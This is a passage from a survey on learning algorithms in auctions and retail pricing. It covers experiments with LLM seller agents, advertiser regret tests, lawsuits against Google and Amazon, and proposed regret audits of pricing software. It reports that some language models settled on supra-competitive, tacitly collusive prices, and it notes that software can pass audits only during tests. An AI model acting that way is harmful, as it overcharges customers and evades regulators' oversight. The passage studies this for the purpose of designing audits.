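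| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. Similarly, in four of the Gemini runs all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. An auditor who looked only at profits would mistake these markets for competitive ones, even though customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged.

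Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee reports that the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. But Lee tested seven mixtures, and none of the individual effects is statistically significant after the standard correction for multiple comparisons.

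Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, but in mixed markets DeepSeek made the most profit, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The other sellers charged a few cents less than Gemini and took some of its customers. After round 30, Gemini cut its price in only 22 percent of the cases where a rival had just undercut it.

These models don't behave like low-regret learners. When all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round, but a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. A seller that keeps charging 2.05 therefore has an external regret of at least 0.14 a round. The theorems showing that mean-based or low-swap-regret sellers end up at competitive prices don't apply to sellers with that much regret.

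### Hidden tastes and changing demand

In a real store, a seller also has to work out what customers want. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bazaar, a benchmark that tests this. A language model runs a store with 24 customers and three competitors. Every round, each customer asks all four sellers for an offer and takes the best one. An offer is a price and one of 125 versions of the product, and the model doesn't know which versions a customer likes. After each sale, it sees the winning offer but not the losing ones. The competitors simply raise their margin after a win and lower it after a loss. Between rounds 31 and 40, half of the customers change their tastes without notice.

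Ahmed and colleagues tested 21 configurations of 11 models, mostly ten times each, over about 79 rounds.

| Seller | Profit | Auctions won | Profit per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | 68% | $2.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | 78% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | 76% | $1.38 |
| Thompson sampling | $1,426 | 66% | $1.17 |
| EXP4 | $1,023 | 36% | $1.57 |
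| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | 36% | $0.40 |

Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. EXP4 is a relative of EXP3 that learns which of several strategies to follow. Twelve of the 21 language model configurations earned more than Thompson sampling, and nine earned less. The comparison favors the language models, because they saw the winning offers while the bandit algorithms learned only whether they had won.

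Even the best model earned less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have made. That seller can change its offer every round, so falling far short of it doesn't imply high external regret. Adapting to changes in taste was a clearer weakness. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved most in the first 30 rounds, raising their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points, but they lost 19 points on average after tastes changed and didn't recover them.

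### Do real advertisers have low regret?

Nearly all the efficiency bounds assume that bidders have low regret. This is hard to check in a real auction because regret depends on what a click is worth to the advertiser, which outsiders don't know. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) instead ask whether any value per click would give the advertiser's bids low regret.

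Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $60 in a week. The platform has everyone's bids, so it can work out how many clicks a different bid would have won and what they would have cost.

| | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $60 |
| A fixed lower bid | 70 | $30 |
| A fixed higher bid | 120 | $90 |

The lower bid would have saved $30 but lost 30 clicks, so it would have been better only if a click is worth less than $1. The higher bid would have added 20 clicks for $30, so it would have been better only if a click is worth more than $1.50. If a click is worth between $1 and $1.50, the advertiser has no regret.

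Now suppose the higher bid would have cost only $76, so that each extra click would have cost $0.80. The advertiser should then have bid higher if a click is worth more than $0.80 to it, and lower if a click is worth $0.80 or less, so its actual bids were not the best choice at any value. They fit best at a value of $0.92, where the advertiser made $32 and either alternative would have made $34.40. Whatever a click is worth, the advertiser therefore earned at least 7 percent less than it could have with a fixed bid.

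In general, let ΔP(b) be the number of clicks that bid b would have added and ΔC(b) the cost it would have added. The advertiser's regret at value v is at most ε if

v × ΔP(b) − ΔC(b) ≤ ε for every bid b.

Each bid rules out the combinations of value and regret on one side of a straight line, and the researchers look for the smallest regret that remains.

They applied this test to nine advertiser accounts on Microsoft's Bing over one week. All nine were in the same industry and changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, so they probably used software. In each account, about 30 percent of the ads had essentially no regret. Regret for the other 70 percent was spread almost evenly between 0 and 40 percent, so a typical ad in this group earned about a fifth less than the best fixed bid would have.

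Given these numbers, Braverman and colleagues were generous to call bidding on Bing largely consistent with no-regret learning. The method also favors the advertisers, because it assigns each one the value that makes its bids look best. But it assumes that this value stayed the same all week, and if it changed, sensible bids could look like mistakes. Nekipelov and colleagues think many of the ads were still in a learning phase, which would fit the slow start of the pricing algorithms.

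In a laboratory, researchers can assign the values themselves and see whether the test recovers them. Nisan and Noti did this with people who bid for ad positions, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016). The estimates rose with the assigned values. But people with low values usually ended up in the cheap positions, and their bids would have made almost as much sense if their values had been even lower, so the test had trouble ruling out estimates that were too low. For people with high values, it had trouble ruling out estimates that were too high. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) refines the test by averaging over all the possible values, with more weight on those with less regret, instead of picking the single best one.

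Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, used Bing data again for a harder test, predicting what advertisers would bid next. The data covered 13 popular keywords and several thousand bidders over two weeks. They estimated each bidder's value and then fitted learning rules to its bids, such as one that moves the bid a little in whichever direction would have raised profit. While the market stayed much the same, this rule predicted about as well as standard machine-learning forecasts. When the market changed, the learning rules predicted significantly better than those forecasts. They also predicted better than the usual economic assumption that bidders always play the best response to the current competition. Assuming that advertisers care about being seen as well as about clicks improved the predictions further.

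None of these tests identifies the algorithm an advertiser uses, and a seller's ability to exploit a bidder depends on that algorithm. A gradual rule can fit the data well even if a person is making the changes by hand. Still, Noti and Syrgkanis showed that a platform can use its own records to forecast how bidders will react to a change in the market, which is the kind of forecast a seller would need to exploit them.

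### Pricing software in the field

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see prices but usually not the programs that set them. Lee reviews the main field studies. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German gas stations rose in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others. Musolff found patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement.

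These studies support the concern that pricing software can raise prices without communication, but they don't show how. Margins could rise because algorithms punish price cuts, because they experiment too little, or because one seller takes advantage of another's predictable responses. The German result counts somewhat against the last explanation, at least when only one seller has software, since margins didn't rise in that case.

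### How Google adjusts its ad auctions

Lawsuits against Google and Amazon have revealed more about how platforms set prices than outside researchers could learn. This evidence does not prove that either company used the theoretical attack on learning bidders, which requires a price schedule designed around how the bidders learn.

In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized online search. He found that the company "has profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for search text ads, a passage Israel quotes in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. According to the ruling, Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions", and little held it back except the risk of bad publicity. AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286 page search antitrust ruling against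 Google* quotes these findings.

In slides shown in the case, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who agreed that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm: "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer." The department accused Google of using "knobs" and "tunings" to raise prices.

A small change in how a platform scores ads can greatly increase what an advertiser pays. In the Ad Rank example from the first section, the first advertiser pays just enough to beat a score of 50. If the platform changed its formula so that the second ad scored 60, the first advertiser would pay 20 percent more for each click. All bids and positions would stay the same, and the advertiser would see only a higher bill.

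Gradual, unannounced increases like this would work well against a mean-based bidder, which still counts the cheap clicks it got in the past. But they would also work against fully rational advertisers with nowhere else to advertise. The judge gave the second explanation, basing his finding on Google's market power and not on how advertisers learn. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether advertisers kept placing bids that their recent results no longer justified.

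Google has appealed the search monopoly verdict, arguing in a brief that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The trial court has ordered Google to disclose changes to its ad auctions, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*.

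An allegation about Google's display-ad exchange comes closer to the theory. In a lawsuit first filed in 2020, Texas and other states allege that Google's Reserve Price Optimization program used buyers' past bids to set individual reserve prices for them. Google disputes the states' case. If the allegation is true, the seller was learning from the buyers, and a buyer who understood this would have had a reason to bid less. In the falling-reserve schedule in the third section, the seller instead profits from what the buyer learns.

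In a separate federal case, a judge ruled in April 2025 that Google's conduct in advertising technology had "substantially harmed" its publisher customers (Los Angeles Times, *The anti-trust tides have turned*, 2025). The judge later ordered Google to change its conduct but refused to break up the business (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Google is appealing this case too. It also wants to postpone a related trial in New York, but website publishers oppose the delay (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

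### Amazon and the rivals that follow its prices

The best-known allegation of strategic play against other companies' pricing algorithms concerns Amazon. In a monopoly lawsuit filed in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) describes a secret Amazon program called Project Nessie. According to the complaint, the program predicted which price increases other online stores would follow, and Amazon made those increases and kept the prices high once the other stores had followed. The FTC says this brought in more than $1 billion.

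The earlier pricing example, with a Nash price of 0.4, shows why such predictions are valuable. Suppose a seller raises its price from 0.4 to 0.5. If the rival stays at 0.4, the seller earns 0.135 a round instead of 0.144. If the rival copies the new price, each earns 0.165. A failed attempt costs 0.009, and one round after a successful attempt brings in an extra 0.021, so trying can be profitable even when the rival might not follow. A seller that can predict which rivals will follow also avoids the failed attempts.

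The leader earns 0.165, more than its Stackelberg value of 0.146, because a rival that copies prices isn't choosing its best response. But the rival gains just as much as the leader, and both gains come from customers. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon exploited the way other stores' software reacted to its prices, though that software may have followed a fixed matching rule without learning.

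Amazon says the FTC mischaracterizes Nessie. According to the company, the program was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and the company dropped it years ago because it didn't work as intended. No court has yet decided which account is right. The trial was due to start in late March 2027, but a California judge has called the January start of a related trial unrealistic, and the two sides disagree about whether the FTC trial should move as a result, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

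In a newer case, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon on August 31, 2026, alleging that it manipulated what brands and sellers paid for ads on its site (Selyukh 2026, *The U.S. sues Amazon again*). They put the secret overcharges at more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. These are allegations in a case that is only three months old. If a platform does charge more than its published rules imply, the advertisers who trust the rules are hurt most. Bidding one's full value is safe in a true second-price auction, but not if the platform can quietly raise the price toward the winner's own bid. An algorithm that learns only from its own costs and sales would eventually detect that its high bids had become less profitable, but a mean-based one would detect this late.

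## What can platforms and regulators do?

A platform chooses the auction format and reserve prices, and it often runs the bidding agents too, so it could fix many of the problems described in earlier sections. Some of these fixes would lower its revenue, though, and it will be less willing to adopt those than the ones that would raise it.

### An auction in which losing bids matter

In the second-price auction with values of 1 and 0.5, the losing agent stops learning early and the winner pays about 0.27 instead of 0.5. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* proves that truthful auctions without randomness generally have this problem when both agents run multiplicative weights at similar learning rates. The loser has to learn to bid its true value during the short period when the winner still makes low bids, and it does so only if it learns much faster than the winner. A platform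 running both agents could arrange that if it knew which one would lose. But if it sets the learning rates before it knows the values, the loser fails to learn to bid its true value at least half the time.

The paper's solution is to give every bid some chance of winning. Its *staircase auction* for two bidders, with bids between 0 and 1, works as follows.

1. Pick one of the bidders with a coin flip, ignoring the bids.
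2. Give that bidder the item with a probability equal to its bid. Otherwise, nobody gets it.
3. Charge a price that makes truthful bidding best, which for a bid of b averages b²/4 a round.

In the staircase auction, a bidder with value v who bids b earns vb/2 − b²/4 on average. This is highest when b = v, and any other bid earns (v − b)²/4 less, so a mean-based agent eventually settles on bidding its true value, whatever its learning rate. This also holds if the platform uses the staircase auction only occasionally and a second-price auction the rest of the time.

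With truthful bids of 1 and 0.5, the staircase auction leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and brings in only 0.31 a round. But if the platform uses it rarely, the agents learn slowly. The table shows approximate revenue over a million auctions when both agents run multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.002 and bid in steps of 0.01.

| Auction | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price throughout | 0.27 |
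| Staircase one time in ten, otherwise second-price | 0.36 |
| Staircase for the first 100,000 rounds, then second-price | 0.40 |
| Second-price with truthful bids | 0.50 |

In the third row, the losing agent's bids average 0.42 when the platform switches to the second-price auction, and they stay there because nothing in that auction changes them.

The paper proves that changing the auction once also helps in general. A platform that uses one auction throughout loses at least order T^(3/4) over T rounds, compared with truthful second-price bidding. If it switches once, at a time fixed in advance, it can reduce the loss to order √T. But that bound also grows with the square of the number of bid steps, so with 100 steps it gives no useful guarantee over a million rounds.

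Randomness can raise an auction's revenue when bidders are learning, even though in Myerson's theory a second-price auction with the right reserve earns the most from rational bidders with values drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. For example, if two bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and they bid truthfully, the best reserve is 0.5 and earns 0.42 a round. If the loser's bids instead settle evenly between 0 and its value, the best reserve is about 0.57 and earns only 0.39. An auction with a small, shrinking share of randomness again earns 0.42 in the long run. It also removes nearly all of a bidder's gain from overstating its value to its own agent.

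Many platforms may not need this fix. If bidders' values change enough from round to round to change their ranking, the usual loser sometimes wins and keeps learning. The fix is most useful when the same few advertisers compete for the same impressions for hours or days, and its main effect is to make the winner pay more.

### Commitment and its price

A seller that runs the same auction every round can earn at most about the Myerson revenue from a no-regret buyer, so a promise never to change the rules would protect advertisers even if they use simple learning software. But it would also rule out the switch in the table, which helps the losing agent learn. Both that switch and the falling reserve are scheduled in advance and don't depend on anyone's bids.

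A milder commitment would be to announce every change when it happens. A mean-based bidder could then clear its records and avoid overpaying. In the falling-reserve example, a buyer that starts afresh at round 4,001 pays 3,000 in total, exactly the Myerson revenue, instead of 3,500. In the free-then-expensive auction, the seller would collect at most 1,500 instead of 4,000, so it would earn more by not starting the scheme. The order that Google disclose changes to its ad auctions could help bidders restart in time if the notices are prompt and precise. However, each restart makes an agent lose some of what it has learned, and a platform could hide an important change among dozens of trivial ones.

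A platform could also promise to charge every advertiser the same price for the same kind of impression. Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, calculate how much revenue it would lose by doing so. Suppose one advertiser values a day's impressions at 100, another values them at 1, and each has a budget of 1. With personal prices, the platform can sell one percent of the impressions to the first advertiser for 1 and the rest to the second for 0.99, collecting 1.99. With a single price, it can collect at most 1.

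No single-price system can guarantee a platform more than half the revenue it would earn from personalized prices. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a *first-price pacing equilibrium* always earns at least half. In this equilibrium, the platform scales down each advertiser's values just enough to keep it within its budget, and the highest scaled value becomes the price. If campaigns start and end on different days and the platform recalculates daily, it is still guaranteed at least a quarter of the revenue from personalized prices.

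These results take the advertisers' stated budgets and values as given. Earlier experiments on real data, which Caragiannis and colleagues cite, found that advertisers had little to gain by misstating them. In the eighth section's example, two advertisers halved the price by halving their stated budgets, but each had much more influence on the price than an advertiser in a large market would.

### When the platform writes the agent

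A platform could also give every advertiser a strategically robust agent, but this would cap its own revenue, whereas the randomized auctions raise its revenue by making the losing agent bid more. Without regulation, a platform will therefore probably fix learning failures that make bids too low before those that make bids too high.

The platform can also exploit an agent it wrote simply by making it bid higher, since it knows the advertiser's stated value. The advertiser's best protection is a complete record of its auctions, including the bid to beat in each one. The advertiser can then calculate its regret exactly, as Hartline notes for this kind of data. It doesn't have to guess the value, because it entered that itself.

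An advertiser checking its agent for regret has to choose the right comparison. The agent bid 0.5 whenever its value was 1, even after the reserve fell from 0.5 to 0.25, and earned 6,000 at that value. Always bidding 0.25 would have earned the same, so the agent had no external regret. But after the change it bid 0.25 whenever its value was 0.5, and copying those bids at a value of 1 would have earned 8,000. An advertiser who compares the agent only with fixed bids would miss this loss. The check also fails if the platform reports false competing bids, so an outside auditor would need access to the platform's own logs.

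When advertisers have limited budgets, the platform can't truthfully promise them all low regret, but it could promise a fair share of the wins to those who value all wins equally.

The platform can still look for advertisers whose agents are doing badly by watching their pacing multipliers, because a multiplier that keeps swinging is a sign of regret. In the earlier example of a multiplier that alternated between 0.4 and 0.8, freezing it at the average of 0.6 would raise the agent's profit from 4 to 4.2 per auction, not far below the best possible 4.32. (This assumes that competing bids stay the same, which they wouldn't if every agent were cycling.)

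The monitor has to check spending as well as whether the multiplier is steady, because an agent stuck at 0.4 earns only 3.2 and leaves more than half its budget unspent. Some swings in the multiplier are sensible, since a toy shop's agent should bid differently in December.

### Auditing a seller's regret

Retail pricing has no auctioneer who could redesign the market. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that regulators check each seller's swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. For every price the seller used, the audit estimates whether a different price would have earned more in the same rounds. A seller with low regret passes, whatever its rivals do.

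External regret would be too weak a test. In one of their examples, two sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, but the second always charges 0.66. The first can recognize customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn it more than these two prices do, so it has no external regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66, and swap regret includes that gain.

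The audit has four steps.

1. For each round, the seller records the probability its software gave to each price, the price it posted and the number of units it sold.
2. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have sold, with the same correction as EXP3.
3. It calculates the swap regret for every unit cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest result, because the true cost may be private.
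4. It adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target.

The auditor doesn't need the seller's source code or its rivals' records. This is an advantage because a learning algorithm's code may contain no trace of an intention to collude. Laboratory testing is also risky, since software can comply with the rules only during tests, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

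Step 3 leaves sellers some room to avoid detection. In the earlier pricing example, the true cost is 0 and the Nash price is 0.4. Suppose both sellers charge 0.8 instead. The table shows one seller's regret for different assumed costs.

| Assumed unit cost | Profit at 0.80 | Best price | Profit at best price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.192 | 0.53 | 0.256 | 0.064 |
| 0.20 | 0.144 | 0.63 | 0.169 | 0.025 |
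| 0.53 | 0.064 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0 |

An auditor who knows that the cost is at most 0.2 finds regret of at least 0.025, or 17 percent of the profit. An auditor who accepts costs up to 0.53 finds no regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* reports the same weakness in simulations of Q-learning sellers, who failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow range of costs and passed when the range was too wide. It therefore recommends combining the audit with an investigation of what costs are reasonable in the market. Marketplaces that offer pricing tools could make that investigation easier by logging the costs that sellers often enter.

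The larger problem is how much data the audit needs. Suppose a seller chooses among 20 prices up to 1, posts each at least one percent of the time and faces a target regret of 0.05. By the formula that Hartline and colleagues give for a 95 percent confidence level, even a seller with zero estimated regret could not pass until it had posted about eight billion prices, because the margin of error would be too large. At one price per second, that would take 250 years. With five prices, each posted at least five percent of the time, the number falls to 15 million. Hartline and colleagues call for tests that need less data. Without such a test, the audit is impractical for an ordinary store.

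The later paper relaxes the original audit's requirement that a seller's software try every price, which excludes, for instance, software that always ends prices in 99 cents. The refined audit makes the worst-case assumption about untried prices that is consistent with the data. If a store never charges 0.70 but sells 100 units at 0.60, the auditor can assume that it would have sold up to 100 at 0.70. The seller still passes if its regret is low under this assumption. When software changes its prices slowly, the auditor can also use the recent mix of posted prices in place of the software's own probabilities, which the seller may not have kept.

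### One honest seller isn't enough

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result on random prices is an argument against auditing only some sellers, because a seller that passes the audit can still end up in a market with high prices.

Platforms and regulators can respond by auditing every seller. The random-price seller would fail even if it claimed high costs, because its regret is lowest when the auditor assumes a cost of 1, and that minimum is still 0.26. A seller that keeps one high price has a better chance of passing, as the table above suggests. Partial compliance also helps in larger markets, where the bound by Collina and colleagues tightens with each additional low-regret seller.

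Auditing everybody means punishing mistakes as well as strategies. Hartline points out that a seller who sets a high price to lead others upward looks just like one who doesn't know the price is too high. Both fail the audit, and so will some sellers with poor software. Language models that settle on high prices without being told to cooperate, as some did in Lee's experiments, would also fail.

The audit also requires a seller to ignore how rivals would react. A seller fails if it charges 0.8 against a rival that copies its price, even though it has no policy regret. Judge Stephen Breyer wrote in 1988 that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for this kind of pricing, because a court can't easily order a firm to disregard its competitors' likely reactions. Hartline and colleagues answer that algorithms make such an order practical. Known pricing algorithms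 achieve low swap regret, and a few extra random prices are enough to show that others do too.

### What the law covers

Sellers don't break current US law just by keeping prices high without an agreement. Recent lawsuits and statutes have therefore focused on software that several competitors share, because sharing it may amount to an agreement.

On July 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, a lawsuit by hotel guests. The guests accuse six Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room prices through Cendyn's software, according to the law firm Willkie (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarizes the key allegations: the hotels gave Cendyn current, non-public data on prices and occupancy, received recommendations based on that data and usually followed them. The appeals court found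 that the lower court had paid too little attention to the "complexity and novelty of dynamic pricing algorithms", as quoted in MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026). The appeals court didn't decide whether the allegations are true or whether the software is illegal.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case involving the same software company. It was the only other appeals court to rule on the question, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The two decisions may conflict, which makes Supreme Court review more likely. Even under the newer ruling, using the same tool as a rival isn't illegal by itself. Courts look for signs that each company knew its confidential data helped to set its competitors' prices, according to A&O Shearman.

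California went further with AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (Pillsbury). The law bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade (California Legislature's *AB 325*). The term covers any method "used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data" to influence prices (Troutman). The law also bans coercing another business into adopting such an algorithm's recommendations. It makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. But according to Paul, Weiss, it does not restrict companies' own pricing tools.

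Rules of this kind don't fit most of the sellers in the earlier sections. A seller running EXP3 records only its own prices and sales, so even two sellers running identical copies of it may fall outside California's definition. The rival that draws random prices shares nothing, and the high prices in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* come from sellers that experiment independently. That paper also tests its results in a model of the US apartment rental market, where the Department of Justice has sued the software company RealPage for letting landlords share confidential data. Removing shared data from such a market would not necessarily lower its prices to the competitive level.

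| Why prices are high | Rules on shared software | Regret audit of every seller |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels give private data to one vendor and follow its advice | Likely to apply | Hotels fail if a lower price would have earned more |
| Two stores run separate copies of UCB on their own sales | Unlikely to apply | Both stores fail |
| One store learns and its rival draws random prices | Unlikely to apply | The rival fails |
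| A store imitates a firm with higher costs | Unlikely to apply | The store may pass |

General-purpose language models are harder to classify. If two stores ask the same model for prices and each gives it the other's public prices, they arguably share a method that uses competitor data. A plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

Monopoly law covers what a dominant company does alone, without an agreement with another company. Section 2 of the US Sherman Act and Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can therefore reach a dominant platform that manipulates its own auctions. They don't help against two ordinary stores when neither dominates its market.

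Regulators could bar pricing software from seeing competitors' prices, but experiments by Bichler and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether this would help. Hiding the rival's price lowered prices when language models set them, but standard learning algorithms reached competitive prices much sooner when they had full feedback. For those algorithms, a ban would keep prices high for longer.
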